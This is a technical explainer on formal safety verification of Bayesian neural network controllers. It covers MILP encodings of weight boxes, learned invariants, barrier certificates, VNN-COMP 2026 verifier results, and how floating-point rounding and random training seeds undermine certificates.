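The guarantees from Michelmore et al. and Wicker et al. cover a fixed number of steps. Lechner et al. point out that samples can simulate a system only for a finite time, so they cannot establish its safety over an unlimited one. In the one-weight loop, a fixed weight of 1.01 raises the state by 1 per cent per step. Starting from 1, the state stays below the limit of 1.5 for 40 steps and crosses it at step 41, so a 40-step simulation would find no failure however often it was repeated.

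If a system draws new weights at every step and each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the system will almost surely fail eventually. At ten steps per second, this takes about three years of continuous operation on average, so a 1,000-hour test will probably find no failures.

Longer tests cover a longer but still finite period. For ordinary neural networks, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves safety for unlimited time in a model of straight-line motorway driving. A proof of this kind can use an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside.

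## How can a Bayesian neural network be made surely safe?

An invariant is of little use if the controller can take any action at any moment. A Gaussian distribution gives some probability to every range of weights, however extreme, so a BNN with Gaussian weights nearly always has some chance of an unsafe output. Lechner and colleagues therefore describe BNNs as usually unsafe by default. Clipping the output limits the size of each command but not its direction. In one of their benchmarks, six full-strength commands in the same direction take the system from its target point to an unsafe state. If the BNN draws new weights at every step, such a run of commands will almost surely happen eventually.

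They look for a provably safe set of weights and change the BNN so that the deployed system discards every draw outside that set. In the running example, the system rejects every weight above 1.364. It loses 3.45 per cent of its draws and is then surely safe on T. The average weight falls from 1 to 0.984 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.184. If every vehicle in a fleet applies the restriction, the expected number of vehicles with an unsafe network falls to zero.

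Discarding unsafe weights can make a BNN safe only when the designer controls which weights are drawn, as in a controller. If the BNN instead models a physical system, such as how a car responds to its brakes, discarding the weights that predict a long stopping distance makes the model too optimistic, because the car's actual stopping distance does not change.

### Checking a whole box of weights

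Lechner and colleagues use a box centred on the posterior means, in which each weight and bias may differ from its mean by at most r. With r = 0 the box contains only the mean network, and with an infinite r it contains the whole BNN. In the running example, the largest safe box is the interval from 0.636 to 1.364, so the system now also rejects the harmless weights below 0.636.

To prove a box safe, a solver searches for an input in T and weights in the box that together give an output outside S. If it proves that no such counterexample exists, every network in the box is safe. As with bound propagation, the difficulty is that the neuron inputs ζ_i = Σ_j W_ij · z_j + b_i contain products of two unknowns, W_ij and z_j.

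The encoding avoids these products by removing the weights. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so z_j is at least 0, and W_ij · z_j must lie between (μ_ij − r) · z_j and (μ_ij + r) · z_j, where μ_ij is the mean of the weight. With β_i for the mean of the bias, this gives

Σ_j (μ_ij − r) · z_j + β_i − r ≤ ζ_i ≤ Σ_j (μ_ij + r) · z_j + β_i + r

The means and r are fixed numbers, so both limits are linear in z. Only the ReLUs themselves are not linear. If ζ lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1 turns z = max(0, ζ) into four linear constraints:

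z ≥ 0, z ≥ ζ, z ≤ U · a, z ≤ ζ − L · (1 − a)

The constraints force z to equal ζ when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the best known algorithms for MILPs take exponential time in the worst case. The encoding also needs finite values for L and U, so T and r must be bounded. Other solvers can handle unbounded or non-linear problems, but Lechner and colleagues expect them to scale less well.

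The input layer needs more care because inputs can be negative. Suppose a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the input is −2. The product lies between −2.4 and −1.6, but the constraint for hidden layers would require it to be at least −1.6 and at most −2.4. No number satisfies both conditions, so the solver would find no counterexample and report a false proof of safety. Lechner and colleagues prevent this by splitting each input x into a positive part x⁺ = max(0, x) and a negative part x⁻ = −max(0, −x), which swaps the limits for negative inputs:

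(μ − r) · x⁺ + (μ + r) · x⁻ ≤ W · x ≤ (μ + r) · x⁺ + (μ − r) · x⁻

The split is unnecessary if the sign of each input is known in advance, as with pixel values from 0 to 1, or if the first layer has fixed weights.

In the running example, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output lies between (1 − r)x and (1 + r)x. The largest possible output is 1.1 · (1 + r), which exceeds 1.5 only if r is more than about 0.364, so the solver finds no counterexample when r is below that value.

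### When the encoding is exact

For a fully connected ReLU network, Lechner and colleagues prove that the constraints have a solution exactly when the box contains an unsafe network. If the box contains an unsafe network, the values it computes satisfy all the constraints. Conversely, in any solution, the input to each neuron lies between two limits, which are reached by weights at the ends of their ranges. Moving the weights gradually from one end to the other produces every input in between, including the one in the solution.

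Their proof applies this argument to a whole layer at once, which is not valid for lists of numbers in general. The theorem still holds because no two neurons share an incoming weight, so the argument works for each neuron separately.

The MILP encoding is tighter than interval bound propagation (IBP) because it tracks which neurons depend on the same input. In the earlier example, the output is w₁x − w₂x, and w₁, w₂ and x all lie between 0.9 and 1.1. IBP only bounds the output between −0.4 and 0.4. The MILP uses a single variable for x, so the output is at most 1.1x − 0.9x = 0.2x, which gives the exact maximum of 0.22 at x = 1.1.

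The constraints are no longer exact for convolutional networks. These networks use the same weight at many positions in an image, but the constraints let the solver assign it a different value at each position. A proof of safety remains valid because the constraints cover every real network, but a counterexample may describe a network that cannot exist.

### Can mixed-integer methods handle Bayesian networks?

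This result appears to conflict with *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, where Batten and colleagues write that MILP methods cannot be used directly for BNNs because multiplying the variables for weights in successive layers produces polynomial terms. This is correct if the weights remain variables. In a network that computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), the solver would have to multiply w₂ by a quantity that depends on w₁. Lechner and colleagues avoid this product because a box with fixed limits needs no variables for the weights.

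The trick depends on those fixed limits, because the constraints would contain the nonlinear product r · z_j if the solver also had to find the largest safe r. Lechner and colleagues therefore start with a small r and increase it until the proof fails or time runs out. A safe weight set with a different shape, such as one that limits the sum of two weights, would also need variables for the weights.

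*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) had already used MILP for networks with interval weights, but its aim was to verify large ordinary networks faster by merging neurons. Each merged connection gets the interval from the smallest to the largest original weight, multiplied by the number of neurons merged at its source. For example, four connections with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 between two pairs of neurons become one connection with a weight between 14 and 22. The smaller network can produce every output of the original and usually some others.

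The MILP encoding could also replace linear bound propagation in methods that bound P_safe by adding up many boxes, since it works for any box with fixed limits. It would accept some safe boxes that looser methods reject, but would need much more computation. By contrast, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) encloses the outputs in an interval that may be wider than necessary.

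### An invariant gives safety for unlimited time

In a closed loop, the controller f^w picks an action for the current state, and a known function F gives the next state:

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, f^w(x_t))

For a box W of weights, a safe positive invariant is a set of states, Inv, with three properties:

- Inv contains every initial state.
- If x is in Inv and w is in W, then F(x, f^w(x)) is also in Inv.
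- Inv contains no unsafe state.

The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts in Inv. If it is in Inv at step t, then by the second property it is also in Inv at step t + 1, whichever weights in W the network uses. The system therefore stays in Inv at every step and never reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee does not decay with the number of steps, as guarantees for redrawn weights do.

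In the earlier loop x_{k+1} = w · x_k, with a limit of 1.5, no positive r works if the mean weight is 1, because every box around the mean includes weights above 1, and a system that keeps using such a weight eventually crosses the limit. If the mean is instead 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.05, a box with r = 0.1 permits only weights between 0.8 and 1. These weights map every state between 0 and 1.5 to another state in that range, so the range is a safe positive invariant. The box holds 95.4 per cent of the posterior.

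The proof applies whether the system draws its weights once or at every step. For a controller with a single output, it also covers averaging the outputs of several networks sampled from the box. The output changes continuously with the weights, so at any state the outputs of the networks in the box form an interval. The average lies in that interval, so some network in the box produces it.

Requiring safety for every sequence of weights can be stricter than necessary. Two networks may each be safe when used alone but unsafe when the system switches between them. If the system keeps a single network, the safe box of weights may be larger than the one the method can prove safe.

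### Learning the invariant

Finding an invariant by hand is difficult, so Lechner and colleagues train a second neural network, g, with fixed weights. A state belongs to the candidate invariant if g(x) is at least 0. The algorithm alternates between a learner, which trains g, and a verifier, which looks for errors:

1. Sample initial states, which g should include, and unsafe states, which it should exclude.
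2. Train g on these examples.
3. Search for a state x inside the candidate and weights in the box that together lead to a state x′ outside it. The search uses the MILP encoding of the box, along with encodings of g and F.
4. Search for an initial state outside the candidate, and then for an unsafe state inside it.
5. If any search succeeds, add the counterexample to the training data and return to step 2. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists for any of the three properties, the candidate is a safe positive invariant.

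In step 3, the verifier searches for the pair with the largest drop from g(x) to g(x′). The learner can fix such an error by either excluding x or including x′, so its loss for the pair becomes zero once it does either.

An optional step before training, called bootstrapping, simulates the system from random states and labels each state by whether its simulation reached an unsafe one. Some labels will be wrong because the simulations are short. These errors can slow the search but cannot produce a false proof, since the verifier checks the final candidate independently of the training data.

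The printed algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time. "Undecided" would be more accurate, because failing to find an invariant does not show that an unsafe trajectory exists. Lechner and colleagues do not give a method for proving that a weight set is unsafe, which they leave to future work.

### Three small benchmarks

All the controllers in the experiments have one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons. The tasks are to stabilise an unstable linear system, to keep a pendulum upright, and to avoid an approaching intruder. Lechner and colleagues trained two BNNs for each task, one with Bayesian weights only in the output layer and one with them in both layers. The table gives the largest r that they proved safe, in standard deviations (SD), and the run time.

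| Task | Bayesian layers | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Output | failed | 1.5 SD, 569 s | 2 SD, 760 s |
| Linear system | Both | 0.2 SD, 3 s | 0.5 SD, 6 s | 0.5 SD, 96 s |
| Pendulum | Output | failed | 2 SD, 220 s | 2 SD, 40 s |
| Pendulum | Both | failed | 0.2 SD, 1,729 s | 1.5 SD, 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | Output | failed | failed | 2 SD, 154 s |
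| Collision avoidance | Both | failed | failed | 1.5 SD, 225 s |

Without retraining on counterexamples, the search failed in five of the six cases. It succeeded in four with retraining alone and in all six with retraining and bootstrapping. Lechner and colleagues tried only a few values of r, so somewhat wider boxes may also be safe.

The boxes for the fully Bayesian networks are narrower than they look because the weights have a smaller standard deviation. According to the notes that Lechner and colleagues published with their code, it is 0.05 if both layers are Bayesian and 0.1 if only the output layer is. For the linear system, each weight can therefore vary by only 0.025 in the fully Bayesian network, compared with 0.2 in the other.

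### How much of the posterior is left?

The proof covers the altered BNN, so its value depends partly on how much of the posterior the alteration removes. With 100 independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of each mean holds just under 1 per cent of the posterior probability.

The paper does not give this figure for its own networks, but the layer sizes in its supplement are enough to calculate it. The pendulum controller has two inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, so its output layer has 17 weights and biases and the whole network has 65. The collision-avoidance controller has three inputs, 16 hidden neurons and three outputs, so its output layer has 51 weights and biases and the whole network has 115.

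| Task | Bayesian weights and biases | r | Share of the posterior | SD of each weight after restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, output layer | 17 | 2 SD | 45% | 88% of original |
| Linear system, both layers | 65 | 0.5 SD | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ % | 28% |
| Pendulum, output layer | 17 | 2 SD | 45% | 88% |
| Pendulum, both layers | 65 | 1.5 SD | 0.009% | 74% |
| Collision avoidance, output layer | 51 | 2 SD | 9% | 88% |
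| Collision avoidance, both layers | 115 | 1.5 SD | 0.000007% | 74% |

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, calculated the same shares. Their figures agree for the networks with a Bayesian output layer but are much lower for the fully Bayesian networks, for example 3.6 × 10⁻³⁹ per cent for the linear system. The lower figures fit networks with 97 and 163 weights instead of 65 and 115. Counting the weights between the inputs and the hidden layer twice gives these larger totals. By either count, almost the entire posterior of the fully Bayesian networks lies outside the verified box.

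Lechner and colleagues describe the restriction as rejection sampling, which means drawing from the original distribution until a draw falls inside the box. Rejecting whole weight vectors would be infeasible for the fully Bayesian linear controller, because getting one accepted network would take about 10²⁷ attempts, or some 40 billion years at a billion attempts per second.

If the weights are independent, the system can get the same distribution much faster by drawing each weight separately and redrawing only those that fall outside their limits. With limits 0.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, this takes an average of 2.6 draws per weight, or about 170 for the whole network. The system can also avoid rejection by drawing a uniform random number u between Φ(−k) and Φ(k), where k is the half-width in standard deviations, and setting the weight to μ + σ · Φ⁻¹(u).

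This shortcut does not apply directly to correlated weights, because the likely range of one weight depends on the values of the others. With a stored list of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, the system could keep only the samples inside the box, but there may be none if their share is as small as those in the table.

### What happens to the uncertainty estimates?

Restricting the posterior to the box changes the predictions less than the box's small share of the posterior suggests. For the fully Bayesian collision-avoidance controller, the box contains less than a ten-millionth of the posterior, yet each weight keeps 74 per cent of its original standard deviation. The share is tiny because a draw from the posterior nearly always has a few of its 115 weights outside their limits.

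For the controllers with a single output and a Bayesian output layer, the standard deviation of the output before any clipping falls to 88 per cent of its original value at every state, because the output is a linear function of the random weights. The most uncertain states remain the most uncertain. But a system that prompts a person to take over when the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would need a new threshold of 0.088 to react at the same states. If both layers are Bayesian, the change in uncertainty can differ from state to state.

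Truncating each weight's distribution at 0.5 standard deviations either side of its mean reduces its spread to 28 per cent of the original. The networks' predictions then differ much less, although the training data have not changed. A system that relies on these differences to detect unfamiliar situations could miss many such situations.

For an exact posterior, discarding the weights outside the box is equivalent to starting with a prior that excludes them, so the result is still a valid Bayesian posterior. However, that prior expresses a safety requirement rather than a belief about the task. The spread of the original weights may also reflect little about the data. The standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05 in the code notes match those the paper gives for the priors, which suggests that training adjusted only the means.

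The experiments measured the safe boxes' width and the run time, but not the restricted controllers' performance or uncertainty. A designer who only wants safe control could choose r = 0, which keeps a single network and is easier to verify. A wider box helps if the designer has a use for the controller's randomness.

Lechner and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as such a case, because a controller that learns by trial and error has to vary its actions. They sketch an algorithm, which they did not test, in which the controller explores with weights from the verified box and then updates the means. If an updated mean lies outside the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. The new mean network is therefore safe, but a new box around it extends beyond the old one and needs its own proof.

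### What the proof assumes

The proof requires an exact, deterministic formula for F, and the controller must observe the true state. The MILP version also requires F to be piecewise linear, so Lechner and colleagues replaced the sine function in the pendulum's equation of motion with straight lines. Within the safe range of angles, gravity pulls a real pendulum away from upright 37 to 57 per cent more strongly than in their version. The proof of the invariant therefore applies to the simplified pendulum but does not transfer to a real one.

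Two benchmark definitions in the supplement cannot be correct as printed. In the collision avoidance benchmark, the initial and unsafe states are at the same horizontal distance from the intruder, and some states belong to both sets. In the pendulum equation, the gravity term lacks the time step of 0.05, so a pendulum that starts at 30 degrees would be unsafe after one step whatever the controller did. Both are presumably misprints, since neither system could have an invariant under these definitions.

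Network size is another limit. The controllers have at most 115 weights and biases. According to the code notes, free MILP solvers can handle only the linear system, so the other two tasks need a commercial solver. Batten and colleagues also describe the approach as suitable only for small networks. Even for small networks, the proof relies on the solver's arithmetic being correct.

The same scheme could handle small disturbances with a known bound. The verifier would add a bounded variable to the next state and require the system to stay in Inv for every value of that variable. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can push the system out of any bounded set, which makes sure safety impossible even with perfect control.

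### Continuous time and many boxes

Zeng and colleagues extend the idea to systems that move continuously and follow non-linear laws. They first find out how far a controller may deviate from the mean network without becoming unsafe, and only then look for weights:

1. Fit a polynomial p(x) to the output of the mean network.
2. Find the largest γ for which every command between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ is provably safe.
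3. Draw weight vectors from the posterior and build a small box around each.
4. Keep a box if all its networks stay within γ of p(x) at every state in the domain. To check this, divide the domain into cells and bound how quickly the output can change within each cell.

The proof in step 2 uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is at least 0 at all initial states and negative at all unsafe ones. Wherever B equals 0, it must increase as the system moves, so the system cannot cross into the negative region. For example, suppose the state x changes at a rate equal to the command, the mean network's command is −x, and states with |x| > 1.5 are unsafe. At x = 1.5 the mean command is −1.5. A command that differs from it by less than 1.5 is still negative and pushes the state back, so any γ below 1.5 is safe.

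All the boxes share the same barrier, so the system can safely switch between them. Boxes with separate invariants would not allow this, because a network from one box could take the system to a state outside another box's invariant. The paper's formal definition requires the weights to change continuously over time, which excludes sudden redraws, but the argument should still hold for them because the barrier condition covers every permitted command at each state.

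Zeng and colleagues tested the method on the controllers from the 2021 paper. The table compares the half-widths of the boxes around the mean and gives the total share of the posterior inside Zeng and colleagues' boxes.

| Task | Bayesian layers | Lechner and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Share in all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Output | 2 SD | 2.0 SD | 93% |
| Linear system | Both | 0.5 SD | 2.3 SD | 90% |
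| Pendulum | Output | 2 SD | 2.4 SD | 96% |
| Pendulum | Both | 1.5 SD | 2.4 SD | 82% |
| Collision avoidance | Output | 2 SD | 3.4 SD | 99% |
| Collision avoidance | Both | 1.5 SD | 3.0 SD | 95% |

On six non-linear systems with two to seven state variables, the boxes together held at least 95 per cent of the posterior. If these shares are right, a surely safe controller can keep most of its original distribution. However, the algorithm removes overlaps using a step from the 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues, whose software greatly overstated the combined probability of overlapping boxes. It is unclear whether the shares in the table contain the same error. The widths of the individual boxes do not depend on that step.

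The two widths in each row also may not describe exactly the same system, because the original benchmarks move in discrete steps while the new method is for continuous time. The definition of safety covers a trajectory only while it stays inside the chosen domain, so a system that leaves the domain and then reaches an unsafe state would not violate it.

For linear systems with a fixed-weight neural controller, *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) tries to prove that the safe region itself, with any holes for obstacles, is an invariant. This removes the need for a learner, but the controller must be safe from every starting point in the region, whereas Lechner and colleagues allow the invariant to be a smaller set around the initial states.

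### Systems with random noise

When noise makes sure safety impossible, a stochastic barrier function can still limit the probability of failure. It is a function B of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If B is at most η at the start and its expected value rises by at most c per step, then

Prob(the system reaches an unsafe state within N steps) ≤ η + c · N

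With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the probability of failure is at most 0.02 after 100 steps, but the bound reaches 1 after 9,900 steps and is then useless. If c is 0, the bound stays at 0.01 for any number of steps. The *NeuralNetControlBarrier* page on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms describes a package that uses barrier functions to certify and control systems whose motion is modelled by a neural network with added noise.

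Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) present in their slides a related follow-up that verifies the stability of noisy control systems with neural supermartingales. A supermartingale is a quantity that is not expected to rise from one step to the next, whatever has happened so far. The learned function plays a similar role to the invariant network g, but its guarantee is probabilistic. This is weaker than sure safety, because even an event with probability 1 can fail to happen in some possible execution.

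*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) presents a method that corrects an existing controller's commands using only the controller's outputs, not its formula. In a test on a simple noisy system, a small neural controller behaved unsafely on its own, and the paper reports long-term safety with the correction. Even if none of the test's 100 simulated trajectories failed, they could rule out only failure probabilities above about 3 per cent, so the case for the method rests mainly on its mathematical certificate.

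## How sure is deterministic verification in practice?

Sure safety involves no probability, but a proof of it covers only the problem given to the verifier. The problem consists of a network or a box of weights, an input region T, a safe output set S and a mathematical model of how the network computes its output. For a controller, it also includes the formula for the system's motion.

Suppose a verifier proves that the running example, f(x) = wx, is safe for w = 1.2, because its largest output on T is 1.32 and the limit is 1.5. The proof does not cover a network with w = 1.4, or an input of 1.3, which is outside T and gives an output of 1.56. If harm begins at an output of 1.3, the proof is still correct but the system is dangerous, because the specified limit is too high. The proof also assumes exact multiplication, but computers round the results.

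A verifier can fail to prove that a safe network is safe because its output bounds are too loose or it runs out of time, so only a counterexample shows that a network is unsafe.

### What can current verifiers prove?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, a requirement and a time limit. The tasks include image classification, collision avoidance, power grids and controller stability. The networks have fixed weights, so the results are relevant to checking sampled networks but not boxes of weights.

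The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier cases. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, solving 94 per cent of the problems. Of the other 209, it gave no result for 208 and received a penalty for one. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Not solved |
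|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

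The small safeNLP networks account for almost a third of all the problems. Without them, the winner's success rate falls to 91 per cent. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often a tool would succeed on ordinary images, because several benchmarks leave out the easy cases. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's designers removed images that a simple verifier could handle and images for which an attack found a counterexample.

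The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, although some of these problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet it did not solve 77 of their 200 problems. No tool proved any of the properties for the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1.

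An incomplete verifier can leave many true properties unproved. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bound propagation without splitting the problem. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while three other tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the remaining 47. SuperSimple was therefore inconclusive on 85 properties that the other tools proved.

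Time limits have a similar effect. Before the competition, the designer of another benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Even with 1,000 seconds per problem, 2,994 timed out. For one CIFAR-10 network, the tool certified 66.0 per cent of the test images and timed out on 6.6 per cent. For a wider version, it certified 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent. The true share of robust images could be from 66.0 to 72.6 per cent for the first network and from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent for the second, so it is unclear which is more robust.

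With a time limit of 100 seconds per check, as in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, verifying 292 networks sampled from a BNN could take eight hours for one image.

### How reliable are the verdicts?

The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claim of safety unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false claim can therefore go unnoticed. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect result and gains 10 for a correct one.

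Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while the other five had between 1 and 14. These totals combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false safety proofs alone. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which came second, had no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

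Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. The winner's only penalty came on the hidden counterexamples, where NeuralSAT received eight penalties. SuperSimple received 14 on the logic puzzles.

Other benchmarks are less likely to catch false proofs. On a vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received no penalty, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers because they had removed most of the cases with counterexamples. The lack of a penalty therefore doesn't confirm ACT's claims.

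Some claims of safety are made without proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "safe" if none violates the requirement. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, yet the competition credited 204 of them as correct. The organisers want tools, in the long term, to supply proofs that a separate program could check.

### How rounding can break a proof

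Computers usually store weights and outputs as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. In the 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ under the usual rounding rule. So 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1 when both are calculated from left to right.

A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and even the number of images processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. The result also depends on the number format. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

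*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, which keeps the exact output within the bounds but not always the deployed network's output.

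For example, suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. Every step is exact in this order, so interval arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds of 512. If the deployed network adds 2⁵³ first, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The verifier's interval does not contain this output, even though the interval is correct for the exact sum.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on digit classifiers that they had modified to react to the number format or the order of additions. In an environment that triggered the reaction, accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. All ten configurations missed the dependence on number format and the hardest version of the dependence on addition order, though none of the eight deployment environments triggered the latter. An easier version of the order dependence changed the predictions in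 one environment, and six configurations missed it.

The tested methods include β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which the 2026 winner builds on. The networks were designed to exploit rounding, so the tests show that false proofs are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary networks.

### Including rounding in the certificate

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests for false certificates in ordinary networks as well. It starts with a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the favoured class's lead over a rival can change as the input moves. It certifies an image if the lead over every rival is greater than L · ε, where ε is the largest permitted Euclidean distance from the original.

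For three normally trained image classifiers running in 32-bit format, Murray found false certificates only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual ε values of 0.141 to 0.3, his search through 8-bit images found none. In 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at larger ε, between about 0.0004 and 0.009, so lower precision makes the problem more serious.

Murray then added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so large rounding errors remain after the cancellation. The network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. He found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370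 false certificates, 7.9 per cent of those issued.

His solution is to require a larger lead:

computed lead at x* − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original image x*, and E₂ bounds it at every other permitted input. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies only to exact arithmetic. E₁ links the computed lead at x* to the exact lead there, the Lipschitz constant links that to the exact lead at another permitted input, and E₂ links that to the computed lead at the same input.

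To calculate these limits, Murray uses a standard result for a sum of n products. Apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (sum of the absolute values of the products)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format and 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format. This holds for any order of addition. For the 514 terms in the earlier example, it allows an error of about 1,028 around the exact sum of 512, so the result of 0 is covered. The method carries these errors forward layer by layer and also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

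The larger lead reduced certified accuracy only slightly on the tested networks, except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. In the 16-bit format, the error limits grew too large to be useful. The method covers fully connected ReLU networks. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

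For a BNN, whether rounding matters depends on whether the safety claim is statistical or sure. In the running example, rounding in one 32-bit multiplication changes the output by less than one part in ten million. Fewer than one weight in ten million lies close enough to the boundary at 1.364 for this to change the verdict, so the effect is negligible for a statistical estimate with an error of 0.075. Sure safety allows no exceptions, so its proof has to account for rounding. For a controller, the verifier could treat the rounding error as a small bounded disturbance, if the bound holds for every network in the weight box.

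Rounding also affected the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property that another "refuted", and both could be right. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed reference environment. If its output missed the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earned its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

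### Does a certificate carry over to a retrained network?

A certificate for one set of weights does not apply to another, even if the two networks have the same architecture, training data and accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this matters. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then used α,β-CROWN to check the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

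| Permitted change ε | Average share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The best and worst networks were 83 points apart in certified robustness. The standard deviation in their accuracy was only 0.057 points, so comparing accuracy would reveal almost nothing about these differences. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation in certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

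The MNIST figures come from a range of ε in which the average falls steeply, so a small difference in how much change a network tolerates greatly affects the share certified. The verifier may also cause some of the variation, because a network can be robust but too hard to verify in five minutes. The exact size of the variation is uncertain because the figures come from ten networks of one architecture, and Le and Cao describe the work as preliminary.

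A developer could train several networks and deploy the one with the most certificates, but those certificates would be valid only for the regions checked. Le and Cao tested whether a network that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. The correlation was above 0.96 on MNIST, but for the Mars images they report a minimum of 0.31 in one passage and 0.46 in another. A good result on one set of images may therefore be weak evidence about the next set.

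In 11 earlier papers that compared training methods without confidence intervals, the largest reported improvements in certified robustness ranged from 2 to 10 points. Given the study's results, a difference of that size could be due to the random seed when only one network is trained with each method.

The 28.9 points do not estimate the variation within a BNN, because networks trained with different seeds are not draws from its posterior. Separate training runs can end far apart, while networks drawn from a very narrow posterior are nearly identical. But retraining a BNN can change its approximate posterior, and any estimate or bound for P_safe then has to be recalculated.

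### Sampling inside the verifier

Sampling can also help verify a network whose weights are fixed. Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds when the verifier has a narrower range for each ReLU's input. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gets narrower ranges by running the network on random inputs from T and using the lowest and highest values observed at each neuron.

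A result by the statistician Wilks gives the basic guarantee that, with a chosen probability, at most a chosen fraction of the inputs in T fall outside the sampled limits. For a single limit, the sample size follows from the rule of three, so 2,995 samples are enough to claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most one input in 1,000 exceeds the limit.

The exceptions can still be far outside the limit. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixel changes, each between −ε and ε. The highest possible sum is 784ε, but the highest value in 2,995 random samples is typically between 50ε and 60ε. Almost all random inputs stay below that value, but an attacker can choose the input that reaches 784ε.

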